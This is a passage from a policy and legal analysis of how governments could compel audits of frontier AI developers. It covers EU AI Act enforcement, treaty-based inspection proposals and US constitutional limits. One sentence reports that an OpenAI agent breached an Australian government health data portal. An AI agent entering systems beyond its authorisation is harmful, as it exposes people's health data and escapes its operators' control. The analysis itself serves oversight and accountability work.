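The European Commission regulation does not list trade secrets as a ground for refusing access, but it protects them after the developer has handed them over. Experts must keep sensitive material confidential and follow security protocols. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require the developer to mark its secrets and justify each claim, and may treat unmarked material as non-confidential. To disclose something over the developer's objection, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and then wait at least a week. Confidentiality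 also limits what the public learns, because the regulation gives the Commission's experts no right to publish their conclusions, whereas METR may publish its conclusions about Anthropic.

The Commission sets a deadline for access in each decision and may extend it if the developer gives good reasons before it expires. A developer that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. An earlier draft set the minimum at 14 days, according to a briefing by the law firm CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each step it takes in the investigation restarts that period, but the total normally can't exceed ten years.

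The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a demand. Filing the case doesn't suspend the demand. To delay compliance, the developer has to persuade the court separately that complying before the judgment would do it serious and irreparable harm. A developer that fears for its secrets has a plausible argument, because annulling the demand later wouldn't erase what an expert had already learned about its training methods.

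The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the European market. The Commission must have initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Act's own articles on models don't mention interim measures. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission, which wrote the regulation, gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted.

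### Entry to premises and daily penalties

The Act doesn't let officials enter a developer's premises to check a model. The Commission can enter premises in competition cases under Regulation 1/2003. Since August 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI has given it a similar power for some AI systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. A system is a product built around a model, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's models.

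| | AI models | AI systems built on the developer's own model | Competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to business premises | No | Yes, within the Union | Yes, within the Union |
| Questions to staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalty for continued refusal | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine for refusal | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally the same as for models | 1% of annual turnover |

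Competition inspectors may examine and copy a company's records, seal its offices and ask staff to explain documents. If the company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. In January 1987, under an earlier version of these rules, the German chemical company Hoechst turned inspectors away. A German court at first refused to issue a search warrant, and the inspectors did not get in until April.

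Hoechst then challenged the inspection before the Court of Justice, which ruled in 1989 that Commission officials can't force their way in without the national authorities. It also ruled that a national judge may check that the Commission's order is authentic and that force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Colas Est v France*, that the right to respect for one's home can protect business premises. Later that year, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice ruled that national judges may ask the Commission why it suspects a company, but may not demand the Commission's case file.

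European courts have also annulled inspection decisions. In a 2015 case brought by Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission does not always need a warrant in advance, because judges can review an inspection afterwards. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before the first inspection, about a separate suspicion that the first decision did not cover. In 2023 the court annulled decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews behind its suspicions.

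Under the Digital Omnibus, national judges face almost the same limits when officials inspect AI systems. Officials could enter OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT follows the rules for systems. They could use what they found for other purposes under the AI Act, possibly including a case about the underlying model. But the Deutsche Bahn judgment suggests that a court would object if the inspection had been a pretext to look for evidence about the model.

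Entry would also help less if the training logs were on American servers. The EU's law on foreign subsidies gives the Commission similar inspection powers, which it has used to try to obtain records held abroad. In 2024 it sought the mailboxes of some employees of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Nuctech objected that the data was in China, but the president of the General Court refused to suspend the inspection order. After an unannounced inspection of the online shop Temu in Ireland in December 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu had failed to provide several requested records, including information about its IT systems, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

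It is less certain whether the Commission can impose daily penalties while a developer withholds a model. Article 101 sets out what the Commission must consider when fixing a "fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets a time limit for imposing such payments. But neither text expressly allows the Commission to impose them in a case about a model, or gives a maximum. The Digital Omnibus does both for systems, so a developer could reasonably argue that the legislators would have done the same for models if they had meant to allow daily penalties there. The Commission can still set a higher fine for a longer refusal.

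### Models that are not on the European market

The AI Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, "irrespective of" where they are based. The quotation is from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended text. A developer outside the Union generally has to appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. An American developer therefore can't refuse a demand for access merely because its offices and servers are in California.

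It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that the Commission therefore has no right to examine such a model. The Commission could answer that developers have duties before release, because they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty would make little sense if the Act covered no models before release, but it does not by itself require developers to give access.

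In many cases, the rules probably don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The Act's introductory text says that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps a developer's researchers design the next model might fit that description. But the Commission could argue that the internal model is essential to a product the developer couldn't have built without it.

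A developer can also leave the European market. It would remain liable for what it did before leaving. The Commission could collect a fine from its European assets, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines. If the developer released its later models only outside that market, the Commission would have little basis for demanding access to them.

Some developers have already withheld products from the EU. In 2024 Meta did not release its Llama models that process both images and text there, because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. That cost Meta relatively little, since it gave the models away. A developer that sells subscriptions to European businesses would lose revenue, and its customers might move to a rival that had accepted the Commission's terms.

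### What still binds a developer that won't sign the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act's duties on models. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to letting qualified outside evaluators test models for systemic risks. Signatories are exempt if a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search.

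Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code, while Meta publicly refused, according to Dataconomy. Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it isn't bound by the Code's commitment to outside evaluators, but it must still comply with the Act. It has to document its models, evaluate any that pose a systemic risk and reduce that risk, and show the Commission by adequate means other than the Code that it has done so. xAI must likewise show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. The Commission can request information from both companies, appoint experts to evaluate their models and fine them for refusing access.

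The Digital Omnibus describes the Code's legal effect as limited and says that following the Code does not create a presumption that a developer complies with the Act. A signatory can still rely on the Code as evidence, and the Commission must take commitments made under the Code into account when setting a fine. An outside evaluator whom a signatory turns away can't sue under the Code but can tell the AI Office, which can then use its own powers.

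Until 2 August 2026, the Commission needed a developer's consent to get access to its model. TechStory, a small news site, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission technical access to a model, whereas Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without offering direct access. Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand access and set a deadline.

By the end of September, the Commission had sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, as GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported. The requests concern safety and security, as well as copyright and transparency, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a news report. They are written requests under Article 91, although the report's headline calls them inspections, and they don't mean that the Commission has found any company at fault.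 The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any refused to answer.

### The test case under the AI Act

If the auditor in the test case is a private body that the Commission has not appointed, the AI Act gives it no right to any of the three items. It can only alert the AI Office, which may or may not act.

A Commission-appointed expert would have a better chance, though the developer would probably first object that the model isn't on the market yet. If that objection failed, the Commission could request the training logs as information necessary to check compliance. It could also demand access to the model's weights. The expert might then undo the refusal training by training the model further, which often takes little data, so the developer would not have to build a special version. The developer might still have to supply the computers for this work, and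 it could dispute whether access to the weights includes permission to change them.

The expert could not require the interviews. The Commission can send the company written questions, but lawyers may answer them, and an engineer who knows about an unreported problem may never see them. Officials could question staff during an inspection of an AI system, but the staff who trained the model may work outside the Union.

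The Commission could not punish a refusal in the three weeks before the release. If it gave the developer ten days to hand over the logs and sent its preliminary findings the next day, the developer would then have at least 21 days to reply. Even an unusually fast fine would therefore come more than a week after the release.

Only an interim measure could keep the model off the European market in time. If the Act already covered the model, the Commission could point to the refusal as initial evidence of an infringement. It would still need evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage, and that evidence might be in the logs. Even if the Commission obtained the measure, the developer could release the model in the United States on the planned date.

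## The view that only a treaty can hold

Even if the European Commission keeps a model off the European market, it can't send experts into a data centre in California unless the United States lets them in. People who want an AI treaty cite this limit, because countries without a leading developer can still be harmed by one's mistakes. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia can protest and investigate at home, but it has no right to send inspectors to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

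The leading developers work in a few countries, whose governments may protect them from outsiders. Another country can't overcome that protection by passing a law, because its officials can't enforce the law abroad. Supporters of a treaty conclude that foreign inspectors need one in which the host state, the country where the developer works, promises them legal standing.

### Whether the argument holds

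The claim about geography is mostly right. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most frontier developers, but either government could prevent a useful agreement by staying out. Development may not stay concentrated in these two countries, since companies can build data centres elsewhere. Finke assumes that even if China and all the NATO countries joined an agreement, some states outside it could develop advanced models.

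There is also good evidence that governments protect their own companies. Chinese authorities kept American audit inspectors out for years, and the American government reportedly asked developers to hold back new models from the British institute. A government can also forbid a developer to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and American export controls restrict the sharing of some technical information with foreigners.

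Governments don't always take their developers' side, though. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A host government that can do this could probably also make a developer admit inspectors, but it might not do so for another country's benefit.

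A country can apply its laws to conduct abroad, as the EU does when it regulates American developers, but it can't send officials to enforce them there without the other country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's UN court, set out this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The European Commission can therefore fine an American developer for withholding its training logs, but it can't seize the logs in California.

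Opponents of the treaty view can reply that a high enough fine will make a developer send its logs, so regulators in a large market don't need to seize anything. This works only while the developer wants to sell in that market, and the EU's rules probably miss many models that companies use only internally. Military models are another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems supplied exclusively for those purposes.

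The American inspections of Chinese audit firms are the best example of market pressure, but the inspectors still needed an agreement with Chinese regulators before they could start work. The US Senate never voted on that agreement, so it wasn't a treaty. Foreign inspectors need the host government's permission, which doesn't have to be a treaty, though a treaty makes the permission harder to withdraw.

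The argument also applies only to foreign inspectors. If Americans want their own officials to inspect OpenAI, Congress can pass a statute without consulting any other country.

### How a treaty reaches a private company

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty, but its courts may still be unable to enforce the treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without becoming law that American courts must apply. Some treaties take effect in American law directly, but others need an act of Congress. In Britain, a treaty gives officials no new power over a company until Parliament legislates.

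The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can lead to inspections of private companies. It lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check that members comply with its ban on chemical weapons. Because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, the inspectors have to visit private factories as well as army depots. The United States ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, according to a government notice that vLex reproduces. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and the president delegated the job of obtaining certain warrants to the commerce secretary in June 1999. The inspectors did not visit a commercial American plant until May 2000, three years after the United States had promised other countries inspections that it wasn't yet ready to provide.

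Under the act, when inspectors want to visit a private plant, the government notifies the plant, names the inspectors and explains why the organisation chose the site. It then has to ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. The full text of the act is on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service.

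An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, so the government doesn't need to suspect the plant of wrongdoing. It has to show that the Convention is in force for the United States, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, and that the organisation chose it by the agreed procedure, which for some types of plant is a random draw. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. The act also limits plants that handle the less dangerous categories of chemical to one routine inspection a year.

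A challenge inspection, which one member state requests because it suspects another of cheating, is harder to arrange. If the owner of an American plant refuses consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law. American courts therefore demand more proof in the cases that worry other countries most. The foreign government's evidence may have come from a spy, and it may be unwilling to show that evidence to an American judge.

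An owner can legally refuse consent to an inspection, but it is illegal to wilfully block an authorised one. As Congress passed it, the act allowed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation and counted each day of refusal as a separate violation. Someone who knowingly obstructs an inspection can also go to prison for up to a year.

Some of the act's limits would cause problems in an AI version. Inspectors may not examine research or personnel data unless the Convention requires it. A developer would say that its training logs are research data, so an AI treaty would have to explicitly require access to them. The act also forbids sending samples to a foreign laboratory, but that rule would matter less for AI because inspectors could test a model on computers inside the host country.

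Under the widest exception, the president may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. The Convention gives governments no such general exemption, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach. The company would not violate the act, which prohibits resisting an inspection only if the law authorises it.

The right to inspect therefore rests on both a treaty and a statute. The inspectors from The Hague could not make a private owner admit them without the implementing act, and no foreign government could expect the United States to use that act if there were no Convention. The act's routine warrants also depend on the Convention. If the United States withdrew, officials could no longer truthfully tell a judge that the Convention was in force, and those warrants would end. Congress could avoid this weakness in AI law by giving American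 officials their own power to inspect developers, which would survive the end of a treaty. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this.

### What an AI treaty might contain

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The authority could inspect the most advanced systems and require audits. Their short proposal did not explain what would happen if a state refused or withdrew, but the nuclear rules are a possible guide. The IAEA's inspectors check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. If a state obstructs them, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

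This model fits AI badly in one respect. China and the United States both have a veto on the Security Council, so either could block sanctions against itself for protecting its own developers.

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests a less intrusive arrangement. An international organisation would assess how well each country regulates its own developers and certify the countries that meet a common standard, but it would not inspect companies itself. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. A developer would deal only with its national regulator, which makes espionage less likely. If a government shielded a developer from that regulator, the whole country could lose its certificate and some of its trade. A country could leave whenever it was willing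 to accept those losses.

The scheme works well against a small country that depends on trade. It is weaker against the United States, because other countries would have to give up American AI products and chips to punish it. The governments most able to shield a frontier developer are therefore the hardest to penalise.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would require developers above a computing threshold to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

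Researchers led by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold. Members would move AI chips into monitored facilities, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites. If a state refused to comply, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its AI hardware. A state that wanted to withdraw would first have to help inspectors certify that it couldn't build dangerous AI afterwards.

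The draft's inspectors would mainly check whether a forbidden training run is taking place. This is simpler than judging whether a permitted model is safe, and much of the evidence comes from chips and electricity use. But the draft would outlaw every model above the Illinois threshold, so governments would have to accept a near-halt in frontier development to get the inspections.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for entry. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check a sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the record. A 2024 review of verification methods by Akash Wasil and colleagues included some that need no cooperation from the suspected state, such as satellite images of data centres and measurements of their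 energy use.

Such methods can reveal a large training run that a developer hadn't declared, but an auditor checking a safety claim would still need access to the developer's logs and staff.

Finke describes proposals that would give refusal much more serious consequences. Each member of an agreement would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop development there by withholding it. Finke hopes that states will build such a system but assumes that they won't have one. A great power's main reason to comply would then be to avoid damage to its reputation.

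He focuses on how such an agreement should end. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for loosening the limits. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if a state outside the agreement began to build one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a comparison he cites have notice periods that short. Inspectors would at least keep legal access for four months after a government announced that it was leaving.

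### How far governments have gone

Governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they haven't promised each other inspections. The most important talks are between the United States and China. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they set up the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House description quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents count or what each side has to share.

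Even this channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went slightly further in November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange wouldn't create a right to audit, because officials can compare testing methods without showing each other a model. It could still help later negotiators, who would need to agree on what counts as a competent test.

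Trump then told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Later that day he signed up to a joint declaration with Xi and Vladimir Putin. None of the four points in the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns AI. One describes "the principle of state consent" as paramount, though in a passage about international courts. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

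Trump and Xi reached one understanding about AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither country could easily check whether the other kept this promise, because it would have to examine some of the other's most secret systems. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

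A foreign ministry spokesman called China's AI dialogue with the United States an important pathway but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That position doesn't commit China to admitting inspectors.

American allies have concentrated on protecting technology. The United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes it as a framework for securing sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains.

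The Council of Europe already has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party has to set up its own oversight and report to the others, but the Convention creates no international inspectorate, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

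### Objections to relying on a treaty

AI developers could build several generations of models before negotiators finish a treaty. Formal work on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and the Convention entered into force in 1997. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. The Democrats' 56 seats from January 2027 would be 11 short of the 67 votes needed if all 100 senators voted. Congress would also have to pass an implementing act.

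Governments can agree on a treaty faster when they want to. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty after less than two weeks of final talks in Moscow. But they did so by leaving out underground nuclear tests, because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to check for them. A quick AI treaty could likewise leave out the right of entry, which auditors need most.

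Espionage is a more serious obstacle to inspection for AI than it was for chemicals. An inspector can test a sample for a banned chemical without learning how a company makes its legal products, but an inspector who reads a training log also sees the developer's methods. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Under those conditions, neither government will want the other's nationals reading its developers' logs.

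Negotiators could reduce this risk by recruiting inspectors from other countries and making them work on the developer's premises. They could also let governments reject individual inspectors in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. These measures would reassure a government that fears theft, but they wouldn't persuade one that wants to hide a dangerous model to accept inspections. Other countries might not be able to tell which kind of government they were dealing with.

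It is also unclear what the inspectors would measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. They carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No comparable instrument can detect whether a model will cause harm, and according to the paper, methods for examining a model's inner workings aren't yet conclusive enough for experts everywhere to accept. Two honest inspectors could therefore read the same logs and disagree about whether the developer had broken the treaty. Domestic audits have this problem too, but a national regulator can settle the disagreement, whereas under a treaty each government might believe the inspector whose conclusion suits it.

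Inspectors' access would also be unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI treaty with the same structure would exempt the leading AI countries from inspection, though they are the ones that need it. Poorer countries object to certification because they may lack the staff to regulate AI to an international standard and could lose trade as a result, even though no dangerous developer works there.

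### The test case when the government supports the refusal

Suppose the developer in the test case is American, foreign inspectors make the three requests, and the White House supports the refusal. Without a treaty, the inspectors can't demand anything. Other governments can apply their own market rules, but they are unlikely to get the logs that way within three weeks.

Suppose that the United States has joined an AI treaty and passed an implementing act like the one for chemical weapons. The developer withholds its consent, as the act allows. The inspectors can't apply for a warrant themselves, because only the US government can. If the government doesn't apply, the inspectors don't get the logs. The president could also deny the inspection on national security grounds, and then the developer wouldn't even face a fine.

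The inspectors would do no better with the model. A treaty could count a saved version without refusal training as a sample that the government must let them test inside the country, but somebody would still have to make the developer provide it. Interviews would be the least useful of the three. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question a plant's staff in the presence of government representatives, and under that arrangement an engineer would have to contradict both her employer and her government.

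The United States would be in breach unless the treaty allowed the refusal. It couldn't lawfully withdraw before the release if the treaty required four months' notice. Other members could complain to the treaty's governing body, restrict trade or bar American inspectors from their own developers, but most of these steps take longer than three weeks and none produces the evidence.

A separate domestic audit law might help more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who had joined the scheme could sue the developer even if the federal government preferred not to. That lawsuit would enforce access for the developer's American auditor, so the foreign inspectors would benefit only if the auditor could share its findings.

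Shared keys to AI infrastructure are the only treaty proposal that might stop the release in time. If the developer's chips needed regular approval from several countries, one of the other countries could shut the chips down within days by withholding its key. The inspectors still wouldn't have the logs, and a government willing to support its developer's refusal would probably not have given other countries a key.

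## Would American courts uphold a compelled audit?

An American developer can ask a court to strike down an audit law without first refusing an audit. xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before its training data law took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge let the case go ahead partly because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against xAI. If a judge suspends an audit law during such a case, developers can turn auditors away for months or years without breaking the law.

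A developer's lawyers have four main arguments against a compelled audit: that it is an unreasonable search, that it takes property without payment, that it forces the developer to speak, and that the law gives a private auditor too much public power. Each argument could defeat a badly drafted law, but none rules out compelled audits altogether.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a warehouse owner who had refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The Court also said that an agency can subpoena a company's records without a warrant if the request is limited, relevant and specific, and if the company can ask a judge to review the request before it faces a penalty.

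In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector tried to enter the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business that nobody had complained about. The Court again required a warrant. The government warned that businesses would use the delay to hide violations, but the Court replied that judges can issue warrants without notifying the business.

A warrant of this kind, like the one for routine inspections of chemical plants, is fairly easy to get. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about dog kennels in Kansas, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit explained that officials only have to follow reasonable standards for choosing whom to inspect. The time since the last inspection can be enough. A legislature could therefore let officials apply for a warrant whenever a developer's annual audit is due.

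### Frontier AI as a closely regulated industry

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant because their industry is so closely regulated that they should expect inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection in which police found stolen vehicles at a junkyard that dismantled cars. The Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to regulate it, and the law must restrict inspectors enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

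Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* notes that the Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels, which Los Angeles had required to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court ruled that hotel owners must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they face a penalty for refusing (precompliance review).

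Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* points out that the ruling requires only an opportunity for review, which an administrative subpoena provides. Officers may seize the register while review is pending if they reasonably suspect the owner will tamper with it. An AI law could similarly order a developer to preserve its logs while a judge considers the developer's objection.

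The government's best argument for adding frontier AI to the list is that the technology is dangerous. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Supreme Court said it would be absurd if a hazardous new industry such as nuclear power could never qualify because it had no history of regulation. The Tenth Circuit concluded that a new industry could qualify if it presented a substantial new threat. Appeals courts disagree about whether an industry must be dangerous to qualify. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it.

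The Tenth Circuit also considers an industry's history of warrantless inspections, how extensively it is regulated and whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly. Frontier AI fits the first factor poorly and the other two only moderately. Several states and the European Union regulate developers, but no American law requires them to obtain a licence. The government also can't cite the audit duty itself as proof of close regulation, because a legislature could then avoid the warrant requirement simply by ordering inspections.

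Car junkyards had a short history, so in *Burger* the Supreme Court treated them as a new branch of the old trade in scrap and second-hand goods. Some technology companies raise a similar problem. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) discusses governments' demands for data from Airbnb and Uber, which had entered the highly regulated markets of housing and transport. Frontier AI is not an obvious branch of any older industry with a history of inspections.

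Kansas had regulated boarding kennels since 1991, but a later ruling in the kennel case found that they lacked a long tradition of regulation and did not qualify, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. A court would probably say the same of frontier AI today, though it might give more weight to the danger AI poses. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and developers spent a few years registering, reporting incidents and undergoing assessments, the government would have a better case.

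Even if frontier AI qualified, a court might allow visits by an auditor but object to a permanent presence. In November 2025, the First Circuit upheld a Maine rule that requires lobster boats to carry satellite trackers, which run whenever the boats are in the water. Casemine calls the ruling important because the court applied the *Burger* test to continuous tracking. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objected in a brief to the Supreme Court that *Burger* "authorizes warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance". An embedded evaluator with permanent access to internal systems resembles the tracker more than the junkyard inspection in *Burger*.

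Business groups oppose any expansion of the exception. In a dispute between the car service Wheely and New York, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the lower court had read the exception too broadly and misunderstood precompliance review. A legislature can avoid the dispute over the exception by giving officials subpoena power and developers a quick hearing. Audits would be somewhat slower, but surprise matters less for training logs than for stolen cars, as long as the developer has to preserve the logs.

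### Whether a private auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a state could argue that it doesn't apply to a private auditor the developer chose and paid. The state could point out that listed companies have had to let private auditors examine their books since the 1930s.

A developer would rely on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test their crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and allowed tests in some other cases. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had encouraged them and wanted access to the results, but it upheld the tests as reasonable.

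An audit law goes further than encouragement because it makes access compulsory and sends the results to officials, which is a strong reason to treat the auditor's demand as the government's own. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations would have especially close ties to the government, since they could refer a developer to the attorney general for denying them access. Illinois auditors have weaker ties because the state doesn't license or choose them.

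Courts don't treat every private body with a public role as part of the government, though. In 2002 the Second Circuit held that stockbrokers couldn't use the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination to block interviews with a private securities regulator, because the regulator was not acting for the state. An engineer questioned in an AI audit might also be unable to use the privilege. If a court did treat the auditor as part of the government, the engineer could refuse to give answers that might incriminate her, but the company could not, because corporations don't have that privilege.

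A careful legislature would assume that the Fourth Amendment applies and provide for precompliance review. The review takes a few days, and without it a court could strike down the whole access duty.

### Property rights and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held by six votes to three that the rule took the farmers' right to exclude people from their land. Embedded evaluators with desks at a developer's office would stay much longer than the organisers did.

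The same ruling protects ordinary safety inspections. A government may require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration if the access relates to the risk and is roughly proportionate to it. The Court's examples included inspections of drug makers and nuclear material. A developer that needed a licence to release a model would therefore find it hard to argue that a reasonable inspection was a taking.

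If the law did not require a licence, the government might argue that permission to sell a model is itself the benefit. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where officials had demanded part of raisin growers' crops. It ruled that selling raisins is not a special government benefit and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A model that can break into computer networks is more like a pesticide, but a legislature would strengthen the government's case by setting out the evidence of danger in the statute.

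Auditors can avoid part of this problem by working remotely, since a right to read files doesn't let anyone onto the developer's land. Even if a developer proved a taking, a court would usually award compensation rather than order the audits to end.

Training logs raise a different property question because they contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose data the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but its decision depended mainly on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the agency could disclose some of its data and sought approval anyway, so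 that disclosure was not a taking.

In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, because the law would have taken their trade secrets. Publishing a developer's training log would destroy its value, but an auditor who keeps the log confidential leaves most of that value intact. An audit law should therefore state, before the developer hands anything over, who may see its secrets and what they may do with them.

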